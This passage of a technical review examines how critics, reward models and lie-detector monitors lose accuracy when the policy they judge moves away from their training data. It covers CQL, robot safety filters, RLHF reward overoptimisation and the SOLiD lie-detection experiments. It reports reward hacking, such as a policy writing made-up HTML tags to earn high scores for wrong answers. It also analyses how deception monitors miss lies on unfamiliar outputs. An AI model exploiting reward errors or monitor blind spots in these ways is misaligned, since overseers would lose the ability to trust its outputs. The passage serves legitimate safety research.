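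The average reduction of 9 is α times the amount by which the mean squared weight exceeds one. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this excess as the χ² divergence between the two policies. The same mean squared weight determined the coverage coefficient for reward models, so CQL is most pessimistic where the old data is least informative about the new policy. The proof assumes that every action has a nonzero probability in the logged data. It covers tables, linear models and some nonlinear models, but not deep networks in general.

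To test whether the guarantee held in practice, the researchers took each method's predicted value for its final policy on Hopper and subtracted the policy's actual return. A positive difference means the critic overestimated the policy's value.

| Source of the data | CQL | CQL without E_β[Q] | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained and expert policies | −43 | −151 | +24,050 | +66 |
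| Mixed policies | −11 | −23 | +2,470 | +1,399 |
| Half-trained policy | −7 | −157 | +885,000 | +4 |

Taking the lowest prediction from several critics is a common defence against overestimation, but it failed badly here. With only two critics, the overestimate ranged from 3.7 million to 26 trillion. Critics trained on the same log presumably share many of their errors about what it doesn't contain.

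CQL outperformed earlier methods mainly on logs that mixed several policies. On a mix of random and expert data from Walker2d, a two-legged robot, it scored 91.1, while the best earlier method scored 2.7. On HalfCheetah data from a single half-trained policy, it scored 44.4, slightly below the best competing method's 45.5.

### When the critic predicts harm

A safety critic predicts the probability or severity of future failure, so the policy looks for the action with the lowest score rather than the highest. This favours actions whose danger the critic underestimates.

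Suppose a robot can take a familiar action with a 20% risk of failure or one of two unfamiliar actions, each with a true risk of 30%. The critic predicts the familiar action's risk correctly but misjudges each unfamiliar one by 25 percentage points in a random direction, so it predicts 5% or 55%. A robot that takes the action with the lowest predicted risk chooses an unfamiliar one three times out of four. The average predicted risk of its choice is 8.75%, but the average true risk is 27.5%, slightly higher than the 26.7% it would face if it chose at random.

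*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a hazard critic, which estimates the worst violation that will follow even if the robot acts as safely as possible from then on. The critic's training target contains a minimum over next actions, and if that minimum includes unseen actions, the critic underestimates the hazard. To address this, the method reverses the direction of the expectile loss so that the state value approaches that of the safest logged actions. It also trains two hazard critics and uses the higher prediction.

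A monitor that only blocks commands does not pick the action with the lowest score, although an agent's repeated attempts can have a similar effect. The monitor can still learn the error if its training targets use the minimum score across actions.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains its critic to overestimate risk. The method uses CQL's penalty with the sign reversed, so training raises the predicted probability of failure for actions the current policy favours and lowers it for actions in the data. Before acting, the robot draws up to 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. This strongly favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates, so the overestimate from training has to be large enough to outweigh that effect.

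Bharadhwaj and colleagues proved that after each update the new policy's probability of failure is, with high probability, at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

χ is the permitted probability of failure, ζ is sampling error and Δ is the critic's average overestimate. The last term is the price of changing the policy: δ limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies, and ε is the largest average difference in risk, in any state, between the new policy's actions and the old policy's. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this term is 1,400 times ε. Unless Δ offsets it, the bound exceeds 100% once ε is greater than about 0.0007. The theorem explains why policies should change slowly, but it is too loose to certify much.

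In five simulated robot tasks, the method reduced catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier approaches. But the robot kept collecting data with its current policy during training, so this result does not show that a conservative critic works with only old logs.

### Handing control to a recovery policy

*Recovery RL* (2020) uses two policies. One pursues the task, and the other takes over when failure is likely and steers the robot back to safety. Before the task policy starts training, the system learns from offline data which situations are dangerous. Its trade-off between task successes and safety violations was 2 to 20 times as good as that of five earlier methods in six simulated domains, and 3 times as good on a physical robot avoiding obstacles.

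The critic that triggers the takeover has to assume which policy will choose the steps that follow. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* that *Recovery RL* assumes the task policy, which is untrained at first and gets into danger from almost anywhere. The critic therefore rates many harmless situations as dangerous. They compare this to a learner driver who has gone off a few narrow roads and concludes that nobody can drive on them safely.

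They instead ask what would happen if the recovery policy took over after the proposed action. They prove that, with the best possible recovery policy and exact critics, this rule permits every task policy the old rule permits and possibly more. In a deterministic environment with a suitable threshold, the rule also keeps the robot out of states from which failure is unavoidable, provided failure always comes within a known number of steps. A critic trained on logs meets these conditions only approximately, so they too use an expectile loss to avoid scoring unseen actions.

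A critic that does well on held-out logs may still not produce a safe policy. In *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), a learned safety value reached 99.6% accuracy on held-out trajectories of Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, but the deployed policy had a safety cost of 58.9, above its budget of 20. In a driving task called CarGoal2, accuracy was only 79.8%, but the policy stayed within its budget.

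The problem may also have come from how the policy was trained on the critic's scores. One common method gives each logged action a weight that grows exponentially with its estimated advantage over the alternatives. At a typical setting, overestimating an action by 3 units multiplies its weight by about 20. When the researchers applied such weights to a policy that had learned only from safe data, the policy exceeded the safety budget in five of the seven tasks where it had previously stayed within it. Developers therefore have to test how a policy trained on the critic's scores behaves, as well as measure the critic's accuracy.

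### Safety filters for robots

A safety filter checks the action that any controller proposes and replaces it if necessary, so it is the closest equivalent in robotics to the monitors that guard coding agents.

One kind of filter relies on a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that had never entered a forbidden area. When the model had to predict the result of driving in, it showed the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere. A filter using this prediction would have let the car drive in.

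The UNISafe filter trains several networks to predict the next state and measures how much they disagree. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the predicted outcome as a failure, even if the world model predicts no failure. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that only a small, specified share of familiar trajectories exceeds it. This limits false alarms on familiar data but doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar dangers the filter catches.

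In the main simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The filters were trained on 3,000 recorded attempts and tested from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Failures | Ran out of time | Safe successes | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% | 0% |
| Conservative critic (CQL) | 33% | 4% | 63% | 2.3% |
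| World model without uncertainty | 30% | 1% | 68% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 72% | 37.7% |
| UNISafe, counting all uncertainty | 18% | 28% | 54% | 50.9% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the same filter without uncertainty estimates. CQL, which penalised unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty, did no better than that plain filter. The version in the last row also reacts to randomness inherent in the task, which more training data would not remove. It had about as few failures as the standard version but far more unfinished attempts.

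The threshold strongly affects accuracy. In a separate test with the simulated car, UNISafe recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43%. Lowering it by the same amount had a smaller effect, reducing the share of safe states it recognised to 85%.

Another kind of filter uses a control barrier function, which assigns each state x a number B(x) that is positive or zero if the robot can stay safe from there. The filter changes the proposed action as little as possible while preventing B from falling too fast towards zero. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learn B from logs with the rule

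B(x_t) = min{ ℓ(x_t), max B(x_{t+1}) },

where ℓ is negative in states that count as failures and the maximum is over the robot's next action. A state is therefore only as safe as the best state the robot can reach from it. The maximum invites the usual error, because an unseen action may seem to lead somewhere safer than it does. The researchers again replace it with an expectile over logged transitions.

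They tested the filter, V-OCBF, on a simulated ground vehicle that had to avoid an obstacle, running 500 episodes with each of five random seeds. A controller that only imitated the logs completed 48.9% of episodes safely. BEAR with a safety constraint reached 65.1%. Three earlier barrier methods, each filtering the imitation controller, reached 92.5% to 93.6%, and the strongest offline reinforcement learning method reached 95.8%. V-OCBF, filtering the same imitation controller, reached 98.3%.

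A further comparison isolates the effect of unseen actions. V-OCBF uses a learned model of the vehicle's motion to filter actions, but not to learn B. When the researchers also used the model to learn B, which let training consider actions outside the log, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 1.7% to 5.4%. Tayal and colleagues caution that approximation errors prevent the learned function from being a formal safety certificate.

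These experiments are weaker evidence about changing the guarded policy than they seem from the failure rates. In the block task, the filter guarded the same policy that had generated the training data. In the vehicle task, it guarded a controller that imitated the logs. The filters reduced errors about the unfamiliar actions they considered, but neither test replaced the guarded policy with a very different one. Seo and colleagues came closer to such a test when they replayed 50 recorded failures of a physical robot playing Jenga through their filters. UNISafe let fewer towers collapse than the version without uncertainty, but 50 replays are a small sample.

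### What caution costs

A critic that treats every unfamiliar action as risky will block many safe ones. In the last row of the block table, for example, the robot failed to finish in time in 28% of attempts and succeeded safely less often than with no filter. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, CQL performed worse as the share of random actions in a mix of random and expert data rose. This fits the penalty formula, since a good policy differs more from the data policy when most of the logged actions are random.

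Better estimates of where the danger lies can make a filter both safer and less obstructive. V-OCBF treated a larger region as safe than three earlier barrier methods did, yet had fewer unsafe episodes. On the researchers' measure of that region's size, it scored 92.6%, compared with 81.9% for the most restrictive of the three. UNISafe likewise finished more attempts when it responded only to uncertainty due to lack of knowledge.

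The right amount of caution also depends on what happens after a refusal. A coding agent can usually stop and ask its user, so refusing does little more than delay the work. A car heading for an obstacle has no such option. Zhang and colleagues therefore let their recovery policy try actions outside the log when every known action is dangerous, because an unknown action might be safe.

Conservative training can't be used to determine whether changing access is harmful. In the three-action example, the penalty lowers the value of that action, C, by 29.9 either way, because the formula includes only how often each agent takes it.

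## What happens to a reward model as training moves the policy away from its data?

A language model trained to raise a reward model's score can end up exploiting the reward model's errors, just as a robot that follows a critic can exploit the critic's errors. A reward model's errors don't feed back into its own training targets as a critic's do. But developers usually collect the reward model's training comparisons once, from one policy, and then use the reward model to score a policy that changes with every training step.

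### The steps of RLHF

Developers first train a language model to imitate good example answers. The resulting supervised model, π¹, is the data policy. It writes two responses to each prompt s, and a judge picks the better one. In their main summarisation experiment, Ackermann and colleagues generated 278,496 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and used a large reward model instead of people to label them.

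Developers then train a reward model r on these pairs by minimising the average of the Bradley–Terry loss,

−log σ( r(s, a_w) − r(s, a_l) ),

where a_w is the winning response and a_l the losing one. If both get the same score, the loss is 0.69. If the winner scores 2 points higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss rises to 2.13.

Finally, a copy of π¹ becomes the policy π that reinforcement learning will improve. It writes a response a to each prompt and receives the reward

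r(s, a) − β · log( π(a|s) / π¹(a|s) ).

The logarithm's average over π's own responses is the KL divergence of π from π¹, so the second term penalises the policy for moving away from the supervised model. With β = 0.05, a response that π is 1,000 times as likely to write as π¹ loses about 0.35 points. An algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely, and the cycle repeats.

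In the first batch, π and π¹ are identical, so the reward model scores the kind of response it was trained on. Each update then makes a small difference between them, and over thousands of updates these differences add up. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the reward model as then working on out-of-distribution data. Some developers therefore collect new preferences during training, but the basic procedure doesn't include this step.

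### How true quality rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of overoptimisation. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the measure of true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

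They did this with PPO without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n, in which the policy stays fixed and software keeps the highest-scoring of n responses. This selection also moves the distribution of outputs away from π¹, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

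best-of-n: R(d) = d · (k₁ − k₂ · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (k₁ − k₂ · log d)

The constants k₁ and k₂ differ between the two methods. Roughly, k₁ describes the early gains and k₂ describes how quickly they disappear. If k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0.25 for best-of-n, true quality peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 responses. At d = 4, or 16 nats, the whole gain is gone. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, returning to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n.

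The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small changes to the policy, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

The experiment included the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, it scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, although the gold score was −0.34. Out of 30,000, it scored a description of a pothole highest, and the gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold scores come from a larger reward model that also makes mistakes, so "true quality" in these experiments means agreement with that model.

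Larger reward models were more robust. In reinforcement learning, k₁ stayed about the same as the reward model grew, while k₂ fell smoothly. More data also raised the gold score and reduced the later decline, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. Policy size made surprisingly little difference. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger one had less to gain.

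Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_q, they prove that the gain in true quality is at most

σ_q · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from π¹ cannot raise the bound. The developer can raise it by collecting more comparisons, but only slowly.

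To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained much smaller reward models on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. With noise-free labels, the highest gold score from best-of-n was nearly linear in √(log M), with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. Across that range, √(log M) rises by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, a line in log M fitted almost equally well, so the data don't determine the exact formula, but they clearly rule out gains proportional to M or its square root.

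The problem can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization curve from reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs.

### Why unlimited data may not be enough

Ackermann and colleagues argue that more comparisons from π¹ may never produce the right reward model for a later policy. Let L_π(θ) be the average Bradley–Terry loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs written by π. As the number of comparisons from π¹ grows, training approaches the parameters θ° that minimise L_π¹. But once the policy has become πⁱ, the developer needs the parameters θ* that minimise L_πⁱ. By definition,

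L_πⁱ(θ°) ≥ L_πⁱ(θ*).

The two sides are equal when πⁱ = π¹, which usually holds only for the first update. After that, the reward model is generally an inconsistent estimate, meaning that it doesn't converge to the best available reward model even with unlimited data. The training signal for the policy is then wrong, so training may never reach the best policy.

The argument applies only to a misspecified reward model, which Ackermann and colleagues take to be the usual case. Even then, the inequality doesn't show how much worse θ° is than θ*. For a large reward model and a modest change in policy, the difference could be negligible.

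Their two-dimensional demonstration shows the effect when the reward model is far too simple. An action is a point in a square, and the true reward is a bumpy surface with many peaks and valleys, given by

| ‖a‖ − 0.7 | + sin(4πa₁) + sin(6πa₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the coordinates of the point, ‖a‖ is its distance from the centre and π is the number 3.14…, not a policy. The initial policy draws points from a normal distribution around the centre. The reward model is a network with one hidden layer of four units, which can't reproduce such a surface.

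At first, the reward model ranked pairs of the policy's points accurately. As PPO moved the policy towards higher scores, this accuracy quickly fell, and the true reward improved for a while before getting worse. Refitting the reward model to the same data with importance weights brought the policy close to the optimum within three rounds. The old comparisons therefore contained enough information, but the small network, with its limited flexibility, had been fitted to the wrong region.

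A reward model can, however, become more accurate on a policy's outputs later in training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a summarisation policy with a billion parameters. At several points in training, they sampled new responses from it, labelled them with a gold model and computed the reward model's loss on them. The loss rose at first, but after the reward levelled off, both the loss and the reward's sensitivity to small changes in the policy's parameters fell. This is consistent with the inequality, which compares two reward models on the same policy, not one reward model on two policies.

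### Low average error can still produce a bad policy

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines how much regret the final policy can have when the reward model's error is known to be small. Regret is the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. According to Ackermann and colleagues' summary, a reward model with a small training error can still lead to a policy with large regret if the distribution shifts.

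A small example shows why. Suppose π¹ can write only two responses to a prompt.

| Response | Share of π¹'s responses | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Harmful | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model's average error on π¹'s responses is 0.001, and it can misrank only the 0.2% of pairs that contain one response of each kind. But a policy that maximises the reward model's score always produces the harmful response, so its regret is 0.8, the largest possible here.

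This can happen only if training can push the policy far enough towards the overrated response and that response is rare in the data. An error of size e on a response with probability p adds only p · e to the average error. To rank the harmful response above the ordinary one, the reward model's errors on the two must total at least 0.8, which adds at least 0.0008 to its average error. An average error below 0.0008 would therefore guarantee the right choice. If π¹ wrote the harmful response once in a million times, the average error would have to be below 0.0000008 to guarantee it.

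For a fixed data policy that gives every response some probability, a low enough average error ensures low regret, but no single error level is low enough for all data policies. This guarantee offers little practical reassurance for language models, since almost every long response has an extremely low probability.

In a synthetic setup, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the regret of the policy trained on it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives one reason to distrust accuracy on standard benchmarks, which is that they contain responses from other sources, while RLHF applies the reward model only to responses from the current policy.

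### What the KL penalty buys, and where it fails

The KL penalty makes it costly to favour a response that π¹ rarely wrote. In the two-response example, the policy that maximises the penalised reward writes each response with a probability proportional to

π¹(a|s) · exp( r(s, a) / β ).

With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the policy writes the harmful response 0.7% of the time, compared with 96% at β = 0.02. The penalty works if β is large enough, but how large depends on how badly the reward model overrates rare responses, which the developer doesn't know.

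How much the penalty helps in practice depends on how easily the policy can exploit the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained small Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems. The reward came either from a simple program that checked the answer and its format, or from a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that compared the response with the correct answer. The table shows the share of test problems the trained models solved.

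| Source of reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

Without a penalty, the larger policy became almost useless when a language model supplied the reward. In a similar run, the smaller policy wrote extra brackets and made-up HTML tags that earned high scores for wrong answers. When a program checked the answers, the penalty had no benefit and sometimes slowed learning, which explains why some developers have dropped it for such tasks. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs that succeeded without the penalty.

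It is less clear whether the penalty does anything that stopping training earlier would not. Gao and colleagues varied its strength, β, and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from π¹. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle sooner. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. The Wasserstein paper similarly argues from theory that the penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward by limiting the policy's movement, but does not correct the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects that the penalty controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction, so it discourages useful changes as much as harmful ones.

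The penalty is also weak against bad habits π¹ already has. If 5% of π¹'s responses use a shortcut that the reward model overrates, a policy that uses it every time can have a KL divergence from π¹ of only log 20, or about 3 nats. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that this form of KL divergence penalises a policy for writing what the reference policy rarely writes, but not for abandoning most of what the reference policy does write. In its experiments, which continued training from an already optimised model, raising β to 0.1 briefly improved results before training became unstable. At β = 1, the penalty suppressed all changes.

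Rare but very large errors in the reward model are another weakness. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward model's score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. They prove that if X is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function, some policies achieve arbitrarily high scores with almost no KL divergence from π¹ while being no better than π¹. If X and V are instead light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes true quality grow without limit.

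For example, suppose the chance that the error exceeds t is 1/t². Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion responses. A policy that writes such responses once in 100,000 raises its average score by at least about 10 points. But because it behaves like π¹ the rest of the time, its KL divergence from π¹ is only about 0.00015 nats. If scores followed a normal distribution instead, a policy with the same KL divergence could raise its average by at most 0.017 standard deviations.

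Real reward models seem to produce light-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of token sequences with two open reward models, and most of the evidence suggested light tails, though one test on random sequences was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. But light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are independent of quality, an assumption the researchers think is probably false. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

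Other measures of distance handle rare errors better than KL divergence does. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the importance weight, so even a huge weight adds little if the response remains rare. The χ² divergence, which also determined CQL's average pessimism, depends on the squared weight and is about 100 in the heavy-tailed example. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), which studies robots that plan using learned preferences, cites proofs that a χ² penalty gives guarantees a KL penalty cannot. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a related family, the Rényi divergences, rules out unlimited score inflation for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

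### Unfamiliar responses or selected errors?

There are two possible explanations for the fall in true quality. The policy may be writing unfamiliar responses, which the reward model scores less accurately, or training may be steering the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates. A monitor that only blocks actions also has to judge unfamiliar ones, but the policy isn't trained toward the actions it misjudges.

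If a reward model's errors are random, selecting high-scoring responses makes the scores misleading but doesn't by itself make the responses worse. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. True quality then rises half as much as the score and never falls as the score increases. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline they measured has another cause, and they attribute it mainly to responses outside the training distribution. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length and keep doing so when length no longer helps.

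But selection can also reduce quality without any unfamiliar responses. Suppose 1% of π¹'s responses are of a bad kind that the reward model always scores highest. In the setup of Gao and colleagues, about 1,800 such responses would have appeared in the training data. Best-of-n chooses one of these responses 1% of the time when n = 1, 10% when n = 10 and 63% when n = 100. Increasing n makes a bad choice more likely even though the policy and the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses stay the same.

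*RewardBench 2* (2025) offers some evidence that strong optimisation matters more than an unfamiliar policy does. It first used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from one policy, which corresponds to only 1.8 nats of KL divergence from that policy. The reward models' benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87, even though the benchmark's responses came from a range of models. It then trained the same policy with PPO against 17 of the reward models. The trained policy was much worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from different prompts, even if the reward model scored well on the benchmark. This suggests that a mismatch does the most damage when training can exploit it. But the two experiments used different sets of reward models and measured different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

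Distance from the data is also a poor predictor of harm. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues periodically reset the reference policy in the KL penalty to the current policy, which lets training move further from π¹ over time. For a summarisation policy with a billion parameters, this raised the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. Weakening the original penalty did not achieve the same result. But resets made almost no difference for one of the four policies they tested.

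Some rewards also remain accurate under both pressures, at least for a while. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a language model's estimated probability that an answer was correct as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B. Over 100 steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. The reward's AUROC on these answers was 0.956. The run was short and the questions had definite answers, so the result may not extend to long training on open-ended tasks.

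A cleaner experiment would split the comparisons from π¹ into two halves and fit a reward model to each. The researchers would train a policy against reward model 1 only, then use a gold model to measure how much each reward model overrates the policy's responses. Both would score the same unfamiliar responses, but the policy would have been trained only on reward model 1's scores. Any extra overestimate by reward model 1 would therefore come from training that selected for errors specific to that model.

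The two reward models would still share some errors because they learned from the same kind of data. To account for these errors, the researchers would train another policy directly on the gold score until it had moved equally far from π¹. This policy would also write unfamiliar responses, but without pressure to exploit either reward model. The researchers should match the policies on features such as length and topic as well as on KL divergence, since two policies can move equally far in very different directions.

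Suppose reward model 1 overrates the responses of the policy trained on it by 1.0 point, reward model 2 overrates the same responses by 0.6, and both overrate the gold-trained policy's responses by 0.2. Of reward model 1's error, 0.2 points would then come from unfamiliar responses, 0.4 from training that selects for errors both models share, and 0.4 from training that selects for errors specific to reward model 1. A developer who used reward model 1 only to flag bad responses could expect an error nearer 0.2 than 1.0. If a colleague later trained the policy against reward model 2, the developer should expect an error of about 0.6, even though nobody had trained that policy against reward model 1.

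## How much accuracy do monitors of language models lose on outputs they were not trained on?

A monitor can misjudge outputs unlike those it was trained on, even if it only flags a language model's outputs and so doesn't train the model to exploit its mistakes. The most informative measurements of this loss of accuracy come from lie detectors, which flag responses that a model has reason to know are false or misleading. Researchers have trained these detectors on text from the monitored model, on text from other models and on many kinds of lie, so some experiments can show whether accuracy falls because the text comes from a different model or because it contains a different kind of lie.

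### The same prompts, answered by different models

The most direct test is in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, by the research organisation FAR.AI. It uses SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), a training method from *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. In ordinary RLHF, cheap reviewers may prefer a convincing lie to an awkward truth, which trains the model to lie. SOLiD uses a lie detector to decide which responses go to a more expensive reviewer.

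The researchers first train the detector, a linear probe, on about 3,000 responses labelled truthful or deceptive. It reads the original model's activations at the middle layer, at the last token of the response. They then run it on roughly 50,000 to 55,000 further pairs, each with a truthful and a deceptive response to the same prompt. A simulated cheap reviewer scores the responses that pass, and prefers an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. A simulated expert scores the flagged ones, and prefers a detected lie only about 12% of the time. The researchers train a reward model on these preferences and use it to train the policy. They don't use the detector after the labelling step. Because the detector reads only the original model's activations, changes inside the model can't explain its mistakes here.

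The prompts come from the DolusChat dataset. Each prompt gives the model background facts, at least one of them embarrassing, and a question that an honest answer would have to address. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the original responses, so those responses are off-policy for the Llama and Qwen models in the study.

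To get on-policy responses, the researchers had two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, answer the same prompts. To get a lie, they usually added an instruction to deceive, then removed it from the prompt afterwards. GPT-4o-mini labeled each response truthful or deceptive, and about 90% of the prompts yielded one of each. The researchers note that this selection makes the data only approximately on-policy.

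They then crossed the two sources of detector data with the two sources of fine-tuning data.

| Detector trained on | Detector used on | False alarms at 8B | False alarms at 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' text | Other models' text | Lowest of the four | Lowest of the four |
| Other models' text | Llama's own text | Highest, over half of truthful responses at high recall | Highest of the four |
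| Llama's own text | Other models' text | In between | Almost as high as in the row above |
| Llama's own text | Llama's own text | In between | Low, and similar to the first row up to a recall of 90% |

At 70B, each detector did well on the kind of text it was trained on and badly on the other kind. This is good evidence that the mismatch itself lowers accuracy. If Llama's responses were simply harder to judge, the detector trained on them should have done better on the other models' text than on Llama's.

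At 8B, the difficulty of the text probably matters too, since even the matched detector raised more false alarms on Llama's own responses than its counterpart did on the other models' text. The researchers suggest that the probe gets a cleaner signal from the frontier models' responses because they are shorter and contain fewer failures to follow instructions.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence, partly because the researchers scaled the activation features differently for the two detectors. For the off-policy detector, they rescaled each feature separately, using its average and spread in the other models' text. For the on-policy detector, they divided all features by one number, because this copes better when activations differ in size between training and use. Some of the off-policy detector's false alarms may therefore come from the scaling.

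The labels differ too, because a judge model supplied them for Llama's responses. A larger judge, GPT-4o, given the same instructions, agreed with a human on 86% of 50 DolusChat responses. If some responses labeled as lies are truthful, a detector has to flag many truthful responses to reach 99% recall. But with the same labels, the on-policy detector at 70B kept its false alarms low up to 90% recall, so bad labels can't be the whole explanation.

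### Why the damage appeared as false alarms

The researchers report false-positive rates at a chosen recall between 60% and 99% on the fine-tuning data. A worse detector needs a lower threshold to catch the chosen share of lies, so it flags more truthful responses rather than missing more lies.

Suppose a monitor's scores for truthful responses and for lies are normally distributed with the same spread. With an AUROC of 0.996, a threshold that catches 90% of lies flags 0.7% of truthful responses. Now suppose the lies score lower, so that the AUROC falls to 0.90. Catching 90% of lies then requires flagging 30% of truthful responses, and catching 99% requires flagging 70%. With the old threshold, the monitor would still flag 0.7% of truthful responses but would catch only 26% of lies.

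Most developers would be in the second position, because setting a threshold by its recall on a new policy requires labelled lies from that policy, which developers usually lack. The same mismatch that caused so many false alarms in SOLiD could therefore make a deployed monitor miss lies.

In SOLiD, the main cost of a false alarm is paying an expert to review a truthful response. The mismatch had no clear effect on the honesty of the trained policies. At 8B, policies fine-tuned on the other models' text were more honest whichever detector had labelled it, and at 70B the differences were mostly within the noise.

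### Detectors trained on another dataset

In a separate experiment, the researchers kept DolusChat's original responses but trained the detector on different data. The two sources were MASK, with 1,000 examples whose prompts pressure the model to lie, and TrueFalseFacts, with 612 simple statements, half of them false. FAR.AI's summary of *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* gives the share of truthful responses that each detector flagged at 90% recall.

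| Detector trained on | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | Not reported |

With about 55,000 pairs to label, the Llama figures mean roughly 165, 2,000 and 7,700 unnecessary expert reviews. The Qwen detectors trained on MASK would send about half of all truthful responses to the expert, leaving little reason to use a detector.

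A detector whose MASK examples included denials of facts stated in the prompt did better than one whose examples included repeated denials of well-known facts. DolusChat's lies are also about facts stated in the prompt.

For Llama 8B, the detector trained on MASK flagged up to about half of truthful responses at 99% recall. The result was similar when the prompts still came from DolusChat and only the model writing the responses changed. At this model size, changing the model that wrote the responses seems to have reduced accuracy about as much as changing the dataset, although the detectors' different scaling makes the comparison rough.

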